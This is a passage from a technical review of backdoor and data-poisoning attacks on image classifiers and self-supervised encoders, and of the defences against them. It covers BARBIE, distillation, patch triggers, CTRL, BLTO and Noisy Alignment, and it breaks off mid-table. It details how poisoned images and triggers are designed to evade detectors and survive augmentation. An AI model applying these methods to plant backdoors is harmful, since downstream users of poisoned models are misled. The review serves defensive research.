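to class k. A high score means that v_b dominates, because it takes a large share of v_k to overturn it. For example, suppose the rest of the network is linear, v_b favours b over k by 3 points and v_k favours k over b by 1 point. The prediction flips at β = 0.75. If the two were equally strong, it would flip at 0.5.

The defender has no images, so the method uses optimisation to construct two artificial representations for each class. One makes the network predict the class, and the other also suppresses the remaining classes, which should reveal any backdoor. It then calculates scores for every pair of classes and compares them with the normal range in models known to be clean.

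In a preliminary experiment with real images, ordinary triggers that worked on every class produced unusually high scores for the target class, while Qi and colleagues' patch attack produced unusually low ones. The low scores fit the attack's design, since its cover images keep the trigger from becoming dominant. An attacker who suppresses the trigger too far may therefore create a different abnormality, and the detector checks for scores that are either too high or too low.

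Across four image datasets, BARBIE flagged 99.6% to 100% of models with the patch attack and all models with the blended one, while wrongly flagging at most 3.65% of clean models. BARBIE tests whether a model has a backdoor but doesn't identify the poisoned images. Qi and colleagues tried to identify such images within a dataset, so BARBIE's results don't contradict theirs.

It also needs clean models for comparison. The main tests used 60 for each dataset (30% of the 200 clean models), all with the same architecture as the suspect model. A company that trains many similar classifiers might have that many, but someone who downloads a single model probably won't. Zhang and colleagues designed two further attacks to evade the method, and it caught nearly all the models they backdoored. But those attacks made triggered representations either resemble clean ones or spread out. Neither directly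 trained a model to produce normal competition scores, which would be a harder test.

Detection was less reliable for classifiers built on self-supervised encoders. BARBIE detected at least 97.8% of models backdoored with BadEncoder, an attack by Jia and colleagues. For DRUPE, which also makes the overall distribution of triggered representations resemble that of clean ones, it detected only 74.4% and 86.0% of models on two downstream datasets. The false alarm rate rose to as much as 5.9%. In October 2025, Le, Zhang and colleagues still described many existing defences in *TED++* as vulnerable to attackers who exploit subtle anomalies in distance.

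### Cleaning labelled data with features learned without labels

If fitting false labels creates the gap, a defender can try learning the features without labels. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared features learned with and without labels on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The poisoned images formed their own cluster after ordinary supervised training, but lay close to clean images of their true class after SimCLR training on the same images without labels. For example, a lorry image with the trigger and the label "bird" lay among other lorry images, so its label looked like an ordinary mistake.

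The defence has three stages. The defender first trains an encoder without labels, then freezes it and trains a classifier on top with all the labels, including the false ones. This classifier tends to have a high loss on a mislabelled lorry, because the image's representation resembles those of other lorries. In the third stage, the defender keeps only the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss and fine-tunes the whole model with semi-supervised learning, which uses labelled and unlabelled examples together.

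On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' defence, which uses a self-supervised encoder, cut the success rate of a simple patch attack from 100% to 0.96%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.4%. Success rates stayed below 2% for every attack in the main tests. When they used a supervised encoder instead and kept the other stages, the attacks succeeded at least 98.4% of the time, so most of the protection evidently came from learning the features without labels.

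Those tests predate Qi and colleagues' attacks. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, ran the three-stage defence against them. It reduced the patch version's success rate from 80.9% to 1.8% but raised the blended version's from 64.9% to 99.97%. They don't explain the increase. The semi-supervised stage is a plausible cause, because it lets the model assign its own labels to the unlabelled images, and a few surviving payload images could spread the target label to others. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) found that backdoor attacks are very effective against semi-supervised learning.

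Sabolić and colleagues avoid that stage. They also start with SimCLR, but then model the distribution of representations with each label separately. For an image with label y and representation z, they calculate

s(z) = p_y(z) / max p_y′(z)

where p_y is the estimated density for label y and the maximum runs over all other labels. A clean bird should have a high density under "bird" and a low one elsewhere. A triggered lorry labelled "bird" should have a high density under "lorry" and so a low score. Attacks that distort images more heavily can push them away from every class, and the method reverses the score for those. Once it has identified the target class, it trains a classifier without the suspicious images and then fine-tunes it on the most suspicious ones with new labels.

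This reduced the success rates of both new attacks to about 0.2%, with clean accuracy above 92%. Payload images that blend in with clean bird images in a supervised network's latent space can therefore still stand out in a latent space learned without labels.

However, the method found the true classes of these images much less reliably. Its new labels were correct for 42.1% of the suspicious images in the patch attack and 36.5% in the blended one, compared with 88% to 93% for four older attacks. Sabolić and colleagues think the new attacks make payload images more like clean target-class images even in this latent space. Part of the drop may also come from the method relabelling 15% of the target class, or roughly 820 images, when these attacks had only about 500 payload images. The rest must be clean images, which always get a wrong label because the method never gives an image its old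 label back. The relabelling hardly mattered for the patch attack, whose success rate was already 0.18% before fine-tuning.

A more serious limit is that the method must first identify the target class. When a simple patch attack poisoned only 0.1% of the dataset, the method failed to find the class and the attack succeeded 99.06% of the time. Sabolić and colleagues tested the new attacks with payload images making up 1% of the data. Qi and colleagues' main test used 0.3%, which lies between a rate at which the method worked and one at which it failed. *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (2025) treats the correct labels as unknown and infers them while training the classifier. It avoids dividing the data into clean and suspicious parts, partly because adaptive attacks can exploit the rules for doing so.

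This works only if the encoder doesn't learn the trigger during training without labels. Huang and colleagues argued that SimCLR's strong augmentations damage the trigger too much for the encoder to learn it. They left attacks on self-supervised learning out of scope on the grounds that such attackers must control parts of the training process as well as the data. But the attack by Saha and colleagues works by altering images alone.

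## A visible patch in unlabelled images

Saha and colleagues released their attack in May 2021 and presented it at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2022. Two other groups published attacks on encoders within about three months of the release. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned images paired with captions, and Jia and colleagues altered the weights of finished encoders. Only Saha and colleagues limited the attacker to unlabelled images. Saha's and Jia's groups each described their attack as the first on self-supervised learning.

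### From a patched photograph to a wrong label

The attacker picks a target category, such as Rottweilers, and pastes a small multicoloured square at a random place on half of its photographs. In ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, this was about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. The victim trains an encoder on the whole dataset without labels, freezes it and fits a linear classifier on clean, correctly labelled images. In the main test, these labelled images were 1% of ImageNet-100, about 13 per class. Saha and colleagues then pasted the patch on all 5,000 validation images and counted false positives, meaning images from other categories that the classifier assigned to the target.

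They did this for ten categories, each with its own patch, and for three training methods that match two views of an image: MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method that uses a long queue of other images' representations as negatives. BYOL uses no negatives. MSF extends BYOL by also pulling an image's representation towards the nearest neighbours of its other view.

| Method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Share of the 4,950 non-target images | Lowest and highest target | Poisoned encoder, ten times more labels |
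|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% | 96 and 1,480 | 606 (12%) |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% | 289 and 3,682 | 1,872 (38%) |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% | 14 and 2,520 | 1,491 (30%) |

Poisoning did not lower accuracy on clean images, so the attack could not be detected from it. Accuracy was 50.1% with the poisoned MoCo v2 encoder and 49.9% with the clean one, and poisoning slightly raised it for the other two methods. On patched images, accuracy was 38.9% with the poisoned BYOL encoder and 53.2% with the clean one, a difference of about 715 correct answers. False positives rose by more than 1,400, so presumably the classifier would have misclassified about half of the images newly assigned to the target class even without the poisoning.

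Individual results varied widely around the averages. With BYOL, the gas-mask patch caused 74% of non-target images to be classified as gas masks, while the vacuum-cleaner patch caused only 6% to be classified as vacuum cleaners. No category was easy to attack under every method. The tabby-cat patch produced 1,480 false positives with MoCo v2 but 35 with MSF, while the ambulance patch produced 103 with MoCo v2 and 2,520 with MSF. Each category had its own patch, so the differences between categories could be due to the category, the patch or both.

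Giving the victim more labels made the classifier more accurate and the attack stronger. The extra images had no patches, but they probably help the classifier draw a better boundary around the target class, including the region where patched images land. For MSF with Rottweiler as the target class, false positives rose from 14 to 382. The 14 was about the same as a clean encoder's 15, so a downstream test with few labels can miss a backdoor that a better classifier would expose.

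Later measurements of the same attack disagree sharply. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a success rate of 5.5% with MoCo v2 on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. It argues that counting false positives had obscured success rates below 10%, which is fair for the MoCo v2 average but not for BYOL. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 50.9% with MoCo v2 and 70.2% with BYOL, again with about 650 poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues used a different patch and different classes, and Chen and colleagues rescaled the representations before fitting the classifier. Any of these choices could have affected the measured success rates, given how much the original results varied.

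Chen and colleagues also trained a supervised network on the same poisoned images. The attack succeeded 24.8% of the time on ImageNet-100, less than with any of the four self-supervised methods they tried, but 80.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, more than with any of them. Self-supervised learning therefore doesn't always make a model easier to attack with this patch.

### Why the encoder links the patch to the category

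Saha and colleagues think the attack works because the patch is an easy feature to learn. It looks almost the same in every photograph, whereas Rottweilers vary in pose, lighting and background, so detecting the patch is an easy way to match two views of a poisoned image. The patch also appears only on Rottweilers, so the encoder learns it as part of the context for that category. At test time, adding the patch to an image of something else is enough to move the image's representation towards those of Rottweilers.

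Nearly all of the attack's effect depended on the patch being present in both views of target-class images. Saha and colleagues found this by testing another explanation, in which random cropping sometimes leaves the patch in one view and only the dog in the other, and pulling the two views together ties the patch directly to the dog. They changed the training of MoCo v2 so that one view of each poisoned photograph came from the patched version and the other from the clean original. False positives fell from 461 to 52. They then added patched images from random categories, with the patch in both views, to encourage the encoder to learn the patch's appearance, and the count was 47.

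One-sided pairs can still be harmful in settings other than the control. Zhang and colleagues built an attack from such pairs, using composite images in which one crop is likely to contain an object from the target class and the other only the trigger. It succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the simple patch attack. The control probably gave a different result because its patched view still showed a Rottweiler, so the encoder could match the two views by the dog without using the patch. In the composite images, a crop with the trigger often has no dog to match.

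For the attack to work, the patched images have to come from one category. When Saha and colleagues patched a random 5% of the dataset, ten times as many images as before, accuracy on patched images was only 4.9 points lower than with a clean encoder. One of the five patches they tried accounted for most of that drop.

### Close to the target class, but perhaps not mixed in

Saha and colleagues also plotted the latent space with t-SNE, which reduces vectors to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. Patched images from ten categories were scattered across the plot when the encoder was clean, but lay close to the clean images of the target class when it was poisoned. For BYOL and MSF, Saha and colleagues describe the patched images as forming a cluster near that class.

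Such a cluster could still leave a gap that a defender could find. The maps can't show whether it does, because t-SNE distorts distances. They also show patched test images, while a defender cleaning the dataset has to find poisoned training images. Those contain real Rottweilers and may sit closer to clean images.

### Pretraining tasks that don't match views

If the attack depends on matching views, self-supervised methods that don't match views should resist it. Saha and colleagues tested two older methods of this kind: Jigsaw, in which a network works out how shuffled pieces of an image fit together, and RotNet, in which it predicts how far an image has been rotated. Poisoning raised the average number of false positives from 47 to 58 with Jigsaw and from 49 to 63 with RotNet. With ten times more labels, poisoning did not raise the number for either method. But both encoders were also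 poor, with about 20% accuracy on clean images in the main test, so switching to these methods is not a good defence.

With the larger labelled set, poisoning also lowered RotNet's accuracy on patched images, from 34.6% with the clean encoder to 26.6% with the poisoned one, but the errors did not go to the target class. The patch turns with the photograph, so its orientation reveals the rotation that the encoder is trained to predict. The encoder may have learned to use the patch for this task without linking it to a category.

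Masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of an image, are much better encoders, so their result is more interesting. The attack raised false positives only from 13 to 82, or 1.7% of non-target images. A linear classifier on a frozen masked autoencoder did badly with so few labels, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model. They left open whether the attack was weak because of the pretraining task or because fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

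In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) pretrained masked autoencoders on twenty ImageNet classes. They then used other datasets to fit only a classification layer on top of the encoder, without fine-tuning the encoder itself. A single patch still had little effect. On CIFAR-10, the classifier assigned 53.0% of patched images to the target class, compared with 50.2% for a clean encoder. On STL-10, another ten-class dataset, the figures were 28.9% and 15.1%. Fine-tuning is therefore not needed to explain the weak result. Shen and colleagues suggest that masking often hides the patch along with the rest of the image.

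Repeating the patch across the image raised the success rate to 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on STL-10. This counts against the idea that an encoder must match views to learn a link between patch and category. The STL-10 result is more convincing, because a clean encoder assigned only 17.5% of the patched images to the target class. On CIFAR-10 it assigned 57.0%, so the repeated patches caused many of the errors even without a backdoor. The attack was also erratic, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 was zero with another patch design.

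Shen and colleagues applied spectral signatures to the repeated-patch poison and found an average score of 7.51 for poisoned images and 4.31 for clean ones. The poison made up 4.5% of a dataset with twenty classes, or roughly nine-tenths of the target class if the classes were about equal in size. Scores calculated over the whole dataset could therefore reflect the class as much as the patch, so the difference may not show that the older defences can find poison in an encoder trained without labels.

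### How much poison the attack needs

Saha and colleagues poisoned 1% of ImageNet-100, or every image in the target category, and trained an encoder on the dataset with MoCo v2. The attack caused an average of 1,683 false positives, or 34% of non-target images. When they poisoned only 0.05% of the dataset, or about 65 images, the encoder produced almost the same number of false positives as a clean one. Stronger triggers have since made attacks on encoders more effective, but this simple patch has to appear on a substantial share of the target category's images to work.

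Saha and colleagues argue that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough even in a much larger dataset. Their test on the full ImageNet, with a thousand classes and 1.3 million images, gives this only limited support. They poisoned every Rottweiler photograph, which was 0.1% of the dataset and about the same number of images as in the 1% test on ImageNet-100. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, but that is only about 2% of the non-target validation images.

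The figure understates the effect, because many patched images were assigned to similar classes. The five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds, including Rottweilers, Dobermans and schipperkes. In another test, Saha and colleagues spread the same amount of poison over ten kinds of cat, poisoning a tenth of the images in each. Five of the ten classes to which the most patched images were assigned were then cats, led by Egyptian cats with 1,538. The encoder had apparently linked the patch to features that related categories share, and the downstream classifier determined which label those features produced.

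### Distilling a clean encoder from a poisoned one

Saha and colleagues' defence trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the poisoned one, the teacher, on clean unlabelled images. They used an existing method called CompRess. For each image, the teacher measures its similarity to a set of randomly chosen anchor images and converts the similarities into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to one. The student produces its own probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

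Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. For example, if the teacher gives three anchors 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. The student learns which clean images resemble each other but is never trained on the teacher's response to the patch.

They tested this on the MoCo v2 encoders with 1% poison. With a clean set a quarter the size of ImageNet-100, false positives fell from 1,683 to 38, and accuracy on clean images fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. Smaller clean sets removed the backdoor almost as well but lowered accuracy much more. With 5% of ImageNet-100, there were 54 false positives and accuracy was 32.1%.

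Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they used CompRess against their composite-image attack. The attack's success rate fell to about 1% whether the clean set was 5% or 20% of the data, but accuracy fell from 61.2% to 49.4% with the smaller set and to 58.7% with the larger one.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, lost much less accuracy with a clean set of only 5%. They first fine-tuned the poisoned encoder on the clean images to make a better teacher, and gave the student some training of its own before distillation. They tested an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 by building classifiers on it for road signs, house numbers and everyday objects. The patch attack's average success rate fell from 62.0% to 8.9%, and accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.2%. Little of the backdoor remains at 8.9%, since two of the three tasks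 have ten classes, and on those two a classifier that ignored the patch would assign about a tenth of the images to the target class.

The main difficulty is getting a clean set, since a victim who lacks the resources to inspect a scraped collection may not be able to vouch for even a quarter of it. PatchSearch, a later defence, looks for poisoned images in the pretraining data and removes them.

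### A backdoor with no classifier at all

Some users never train a downstream classifier and instead use contrastive clustering, in which a network learns representations and groups the images at the same time, without labels. One part of its loss pulls together two views of an image, much as SimCLR does. The other pushes each cluster to contain the same images under both views. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* that an attacker can exploit both parts with a patch, which the network uses first as an easy feature for matching views and then as a basis for putting patched images in the same cluster.

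In the main test, each class had its own patch during training, and each test image then carried the wrong class's patch. With 10% of the dataset poisoned, clustering accuracy on STL-10 was 76.5% for clean images and 10.4% for patched ones. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, it fell from 88.4% to 73.3%. When the model was trained on clean data, the patches lowered accuracy by at most half a point on either dataset. At a 5% poison rate, accuracy on ImageNet-10 was only 2.1 points lower for patched images than for clean ones.

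On STL-10, accuracy dropped to the level of chance, while normalised mutual information, which measures how well clusters correspond to classes regardless of cluster names, fell from 68.5 to 43.6 out of 100. The images therefore did not simply scatter, and groups of them may have moved together into the wrong clusters. Zhou and colleagues report damage to the clustering as a whole, not how often an image reached a cluster the attacker had chosen, so their figures are not attack success rates.

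This attacker also needs more than the threat model allows, because Zhou and colleagues assume no access to labels, but giving each class its own patch requires knowing the classes. The attack did less damage when they poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, with accuracy falling from 89.3% on clean images to 80.5% on patched ones. The lowest poison rate they tried was ten times the 0.5% that Saha and colleagues used.

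Distillation raised accuracy on patched ImageNet-10 images from 73.3% to 85.8%. Here, however, the teacher was a model trained without poison, and the student started from the poisoned model. A defender who already had such a teacher could presumably use it instead of repairing the poisoned model.

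## A trigger that survives augmentation, and what fine-tuning removes

Saha and colleagues' patch attack depended on the patch appearing in both views of a target-class image, but random cropping often leaves it out of at least one. In 2022, Li and colleagues released CTRL, an attack with a trigger that cropping can't remove. They presented it at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in 2023.

### Why cropping removes a patch but not a pattern

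A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels square. A crop of 23 by 23 pixels covers about half of it and can sit in 100 positions, ten along each side. Only one of those crops contains all of a five-by-five patch placed in a corner, so both views include the whole patch about once in 10,000 tries. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a patch fixed in one corner worked no better than chance. A patch near the middle falls inside every crop of this size, though smaller crops can miss it.

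CTRL's trigger is a faint pattern that repeats across the whole image, so every crop contains part of it. As in the patch attack, the attacker adds it only to images of the target class. The pattern changes colour rather than brightness, which makes it hard to see, but greyscale augmentation should erase it. Li and colleagues' training turned each view grey with a probability of 20%, so both views kept their colour 64% of the time, which was evidently often enough for the attack to work.

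### How matching views could tie the trigger to the class

Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model. Let x be a clean image of the target class, r the trigger and x* the image with the trigger added. Suppose the encoder represents x* as a weighted mix of the two:

f(x*) = (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the trigger. Write x⁺ for a second view of x. Training raises the similarity between two views of x*, which multiplies out to

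f(x*)·f(x*⁺) = (1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α)[f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

The first term compares the image with itself, and the second compares the trigger with itself. The cross term, in square brackets, compares the image with the trigger. Since no similarity can exceed 1, the first two terms contribute at most 0.25 each when α = 0.5. For the total to approach 1, the cross term must therefore approach 0.5, which requires f(x) and f(r) to point in nearly the same direction, so the trigger's representation becomes similar to that of the target class.

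The theorem concerns what happens when the attacker adds the trigger to an image x̃ of another class. It makes two assumptions about a well-trained encoder. Two views of the same image have a similarity of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small, and two unrelated images have a similarity of about zero on average. The first assumption, put into the decomposition, gives

f(x)·f(r) ≥ 1 − ε/(2α(1 − α))

By the second assumption, x̃ itself contributes nothing on average to the similarity between the triggered image and x. Only the trigger contributes, with weight α, so

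average of f(x̃*)·f(x) ≥ α − ε/(2(1 − α))

For ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.14 at α = 0.2 and 0.4 at α = 0.5. It peaks at about 0.55 when α is about 0.78, then falls to 0.4 at α = 0.9 and below zero at α = 0.95. At that weight, the trigger matches itself so well that the first two terms already add up to 0.905, so training does not require the cross term.

A similarity of 0.4 with the target class would not guarantee a wrong label, because at α = 0.5 the triggered image could still have a similarity of up to about 0.5 with images of its true class. At α = 0.78, its similarity is at most 0.22 with the true class and at least 0.55 with the target class.

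The argument depends heavily on the mixing assumption. Cosine similarity treats every representation as a vector of length one, but a mix of two such vectors is shorter unless they are identical. For example, an equal mix of two vectors at right angles has length 0.71. The equation can therefore hold exactly only if the trigger and the target class already share a representation, which is what the argument is meant to show. Rescaling the mix to length one doesn't solve the problem, because two views with the same mix then match perfectly however far apart f(x) and f(r) are. Training would pull f(x) and f(r) together only when the trigger has more weight in one view than in the other.

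α is also fixed in the model, whereas an encoder can learn to give a trigger less weight or ignore it. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity falls. Li and colleagues say only that mixing holds approximately for some encoders, so the theorem is better read as a sketch of a mechanism, and the case for that mechanism depends on measurements.

### Entanglement rises with trigger strength, then falls

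To measure entanglement, Li and colleagues added the trigger to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes. For each triggered image, they found the 100 nearest neighbours among augmented clean images and counted how many belonged to the target class. As they made the trigger stronger, both in training and at test time, the share of neighbours from the target class rose to 100% and then fell gradually to zero. The attack success rate also rose to 100% and fell to zero, but started to fall later.

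Li and colleagues explain the delay by the way a classifier divides the whole latent space among the classes. Triggered inputs can move away from the clean target-class images and still be on the target class's side of the decision boundary.

In their 2023 comparison, Li and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a patch. With SimCLR, the success rate was 9.8% for a patch one pixel wide, 57.0% at five pixels and 0.1% at ten. With BYOL and MoCo, it peaked at about 65% at ten pixels and was below 1% at twenty. These last rates are far below the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, so the largest patches made images less likely to be classified as the target. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to a dominant trigger leaving too little of the target class in the poisoned images for training to associate the trigger with that class.

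A defender might still be able to separate the groups even when the entanglement measure is 100%. The measure counts only clean images as neighbours, so a tight clump of triggered inputs beside the target class would also score 100%. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, found that triggered inputs form a dense group, whatever class the images originally came from. They propose using that density to show that someone has trained an encoder on a marked dataset. CTRL can therefore defeat a test based on nearby clean images and still leave a signal that a density-based test could use.

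### How often CTRL succeeds

With 1% of the dataset poisoned, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85.3% with SimCLR, 61.9% with BYOL and 74.9% with SimSiam, a simpler method that, like BYOL, uses no negatives. On ImageNet-100 the rates were 20.4%, 37.9% and 39.2%. Li and colleagues' version of the patch attack reached 33.2% to 53.1% on CIFAR-10 and 5.5% to 10.2% on ImageNet-100. Since 1% of the dataset is equivalent to a tenth of the target class on CIFAR-10 and the whole class on ImageNet-100, CTRL did worse on ImageNet-100 despite far heavier poisoning relative to class size.

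The paper's abstract reports a success rate of at least 99%, which requires a stronger trigger at test time than in training. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the rate was 36% when the trigger was equally strong in both and 99% when the test trigger was five times as strong. The main tests used a test trigger twice as strong as the training one. Qi and colleagues used the same technique against supervised networks. The weaker training trigger keeps the poisoned images inconspicuous, but the attacker then has to get a more heavily altered image past anyone who sees the input at test time.

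The attack's success rate also depended on the network's architecture. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 85.3% for ResNet-18, the default, to 38.3% for ShuffleNet-V2. That range is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' description of the attack as insensitive to the encoder model.

Other groups have since re-run CTRL with very different results. Besides Dai and colleagues, they include Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), and Chen and colleagues, who compared CTRL with their own 2025 attack, Noisy Alignment. The table gives success rates for each training method on CIFAR-10 and the range across all methods on ImageNet-100.

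| Test of CTRL | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% | – | 20.4–39.2% |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | 98.3% | 61.5% | – | 89.1% | 42.4–48.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% | – | 35.6–46.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 22.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 11.2% (v2) | 0.1–4.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, without blur | 81.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 40.1% (v2) | – |
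| Dai and colleagues | 97.9% | about 66% | 93.2% | about 10% (v2) | near chance |

Blurring explains much of the disagreement. CTRL's trigger survived the augmentations its designers, Li and colleagues, used in 2022: cropping, flipping, colour changes and conversion to grey. When Chen and colleagues added Gaussian blur, a common augmentation, CTRL nearly stopped working, even though they used about five times as many poisoned CIFAR-10 images as the other groups. Blur may also explain Dai and colleagues' result with MoCo v2, which normally includes it. Sun and colleagues' low rates on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain, since on ImageNet-100 CTRL did slightly better in their tests than in Li and colleagues' 2022 tests.

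### Attacks since CTRL

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed triggers to the part of training that spreads different images apart. It also pushes the poisoned images away from one another, which loosens the link between the trigger and the target class. Chen and colleagues suspect the same cause for a decline in their own tests, where the composite-image attack from 2022 reached a success rate of 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data but often became less effective late in training.

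Sun and colleagues' attack, BLTO, optimises the trigger against a simulation of the victim's training so that triggered images stay close to the target class throughout training. At a 1% poison rate, it succeeded 84.6% to 94.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% to 99.8% on ImageNet-100. Dai and colleagues also measured success rates above 90% on CIFAR-10 with all four methods they tried.

It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of CIFAR-10 images with BLTO's trigger were assigned to the target class even when the encoder had not been trained on poisoned data. An ordinary encoder evidently represents the optimised trigger much like the target class. Subtracting the clean-encoder baseline leaves 9 to 18 percentage points attributable to poisoning on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 47 on ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues report a baseline of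 about 10% for CIFAR-10 encoders without a backdoor, so the two groups presumably ran different tests.

Noisy Alignment deals with another obstacle, the original content of the triggered image. CTRL and the patch attack show the encoder the trigger only on target-class images. At test time the trigger may be on a panda, and the panda's features still pull the representation elsewhere. Split that representation into a part of length a along the target's direction and a part of length b at right angles to it. The cosine similarity with the target is then

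a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving b raises it to 0.83, even though a stays the same. Chen and colleagues therefore use composite images, as the 2022 attack did, but join a photograph of the target class to a whole triggered photograph of something else, such as a panda. Matching a crop of one photograph with a crop of the other trains the encoder to disregard the panda whenever the trigger is present.

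With about 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment's success rate ranged from 64.8% with SimCLR to 97.1% with SimSiam, compared with 33.9% and 51.2% for the simple patch attack. With BYOL, the difference was small: 71.4% for Noisy Alignment and 70.2% for the patch attack. Dai and colleagues measured higher rates for Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100, from about 85% to nearly 100%.

Noisy Alignment exploits the augmentation that CTRL was built to withstand. When Chen and colleagues trained without random cropping, the attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 66.1% to 36.1%.

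Dai and colleagues also re-ran the 2022 composite-image attack on CIFAR-10, where it did no better than chance. They attribute the failure to the clean target-class images already in the pretraining data, which interfere with the link the attacker is trying to create. But Noisy Alignment succeeded more than 88% of the time with every training method despite the same clean images, so the design of the composites must matter as well.

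Each of these attacks requires the attacker to know which images belong to the target class. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, considered an attacker who has a copy of an unlabelled dataset and redistributes it with a patch on some of the images. They used an existing encoder to find groups of similar images, either by clustering or by looking for a group whose members resemble one another much more than they resemble the next-nearest images. On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the images chosen by the second method came from a single class, compared with 1.7% for a random choice. The attack on SimCLR then succeeded 74.5% of the time, against 75.0% with the true labels.

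This attacker can't choose the target class. When measuring success, Wang and colleagues treated whichever class received the most triggered images as the target. Clustering was also unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the most common class sometimes made up only about 20% of the images it selected. The clustering results they report for CIFAR-10 come from a run in which that class made up 86.9%.

A trigger can also fail because it resembles an augmentation too closely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved this in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (CVPR 2025) for an idealised encoder that gives every augmented version of an image the same representation. If the trigger is one of the augmentations, such as turning the image grey, the triggered image has the same representation as the ordinary versions, and no classifier can treat it differently. A trigger for an encoder must therefore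 survive the augmentations without being one of them. Zhang and colleagues' attack alters the encoder's weights rather than its training data. When they used this method to plant older invisible triggers based on photo filters and slight warping, the average success rate was only 10.9% to 25.9%.

### Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor unevenly

Li and colleagues tested in 2022 whether CTRL survives when the downstream user retrains the whole model, and Wang and colleagues ran the same test on their patch attack. All the encoders in the table were trained with SimCLR.

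| Attack | Dataset | Success, frozen encoder | Success, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, weaker trigger | CIFAR-10 | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| CTRL, trigger twice as strong | CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 71.7% |
| Patch, images chosen by clustering | CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| Patch, images chosen by similarity | CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 70.4% |
| Patch, images chosen by clustering | ImageNet-100 | 40.3% | 4.2% |
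| Patch, images chosen by similarity | ImageNet-100 | 74.5% | 24.6% |

Li and colleagues describe the effect of fine-tuning on CTRL as modest. That is fair for the weaker trigger, which lost 2.2 points, but less so for the stronger one, which lost 14.6. The 67.3% is also well above the 36% from their test of trigger strength, and they don't explain the difference. They used only 50 labelled images per class by default, so the fine-tuning was light.

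Wang and colleagues used ten times as many labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the backdoor still worked most of the time. On ImageNet-100 it mostly disappeared. The amount of training probably doesn't explain the difference, because the model processed roughly 150,000 images during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and 190,000 on ImageNet-100, counting repeats. The backdoor's 24.6% success rate on ImageNet-100 is still about 25 times chance with a hundred classes, and accuracy was 49.1% on triggered images compared with 64.5% on clean ones.

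Fine-tuning on clean data can therefore weaken a planted backdoor substantially, but a user can't assume the backdoor is gone. These tests also favour the attacker in one respect, because the downstream task had the same classes as the pretraining data.

### When the downstream classes are different

If the attacker targeted trucks but the downstream task has no truck class, triggered inputs get the label of the nearest class in latent space, so the attacker still causes errors but no longer chooses the label. In their 2022 tests, Li and colleagues found that triggered inputs often got the labels of related classes, such as buses, pickup trucks and trains.

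Li and colleagues therefore measure lost accuracy in this setting, rather than attack success, in both papers. In 2022 they pretrained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 data and fitted a classifier for CIFAR-10, which was 55.7% accurate on clean images and 20.5% accurate on triggered ones. Their 2023 comparison also covers the reverse, with pretraining on CIFAR-10 and classification on CIFAR-100.

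| Pretraining and downstream data | Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
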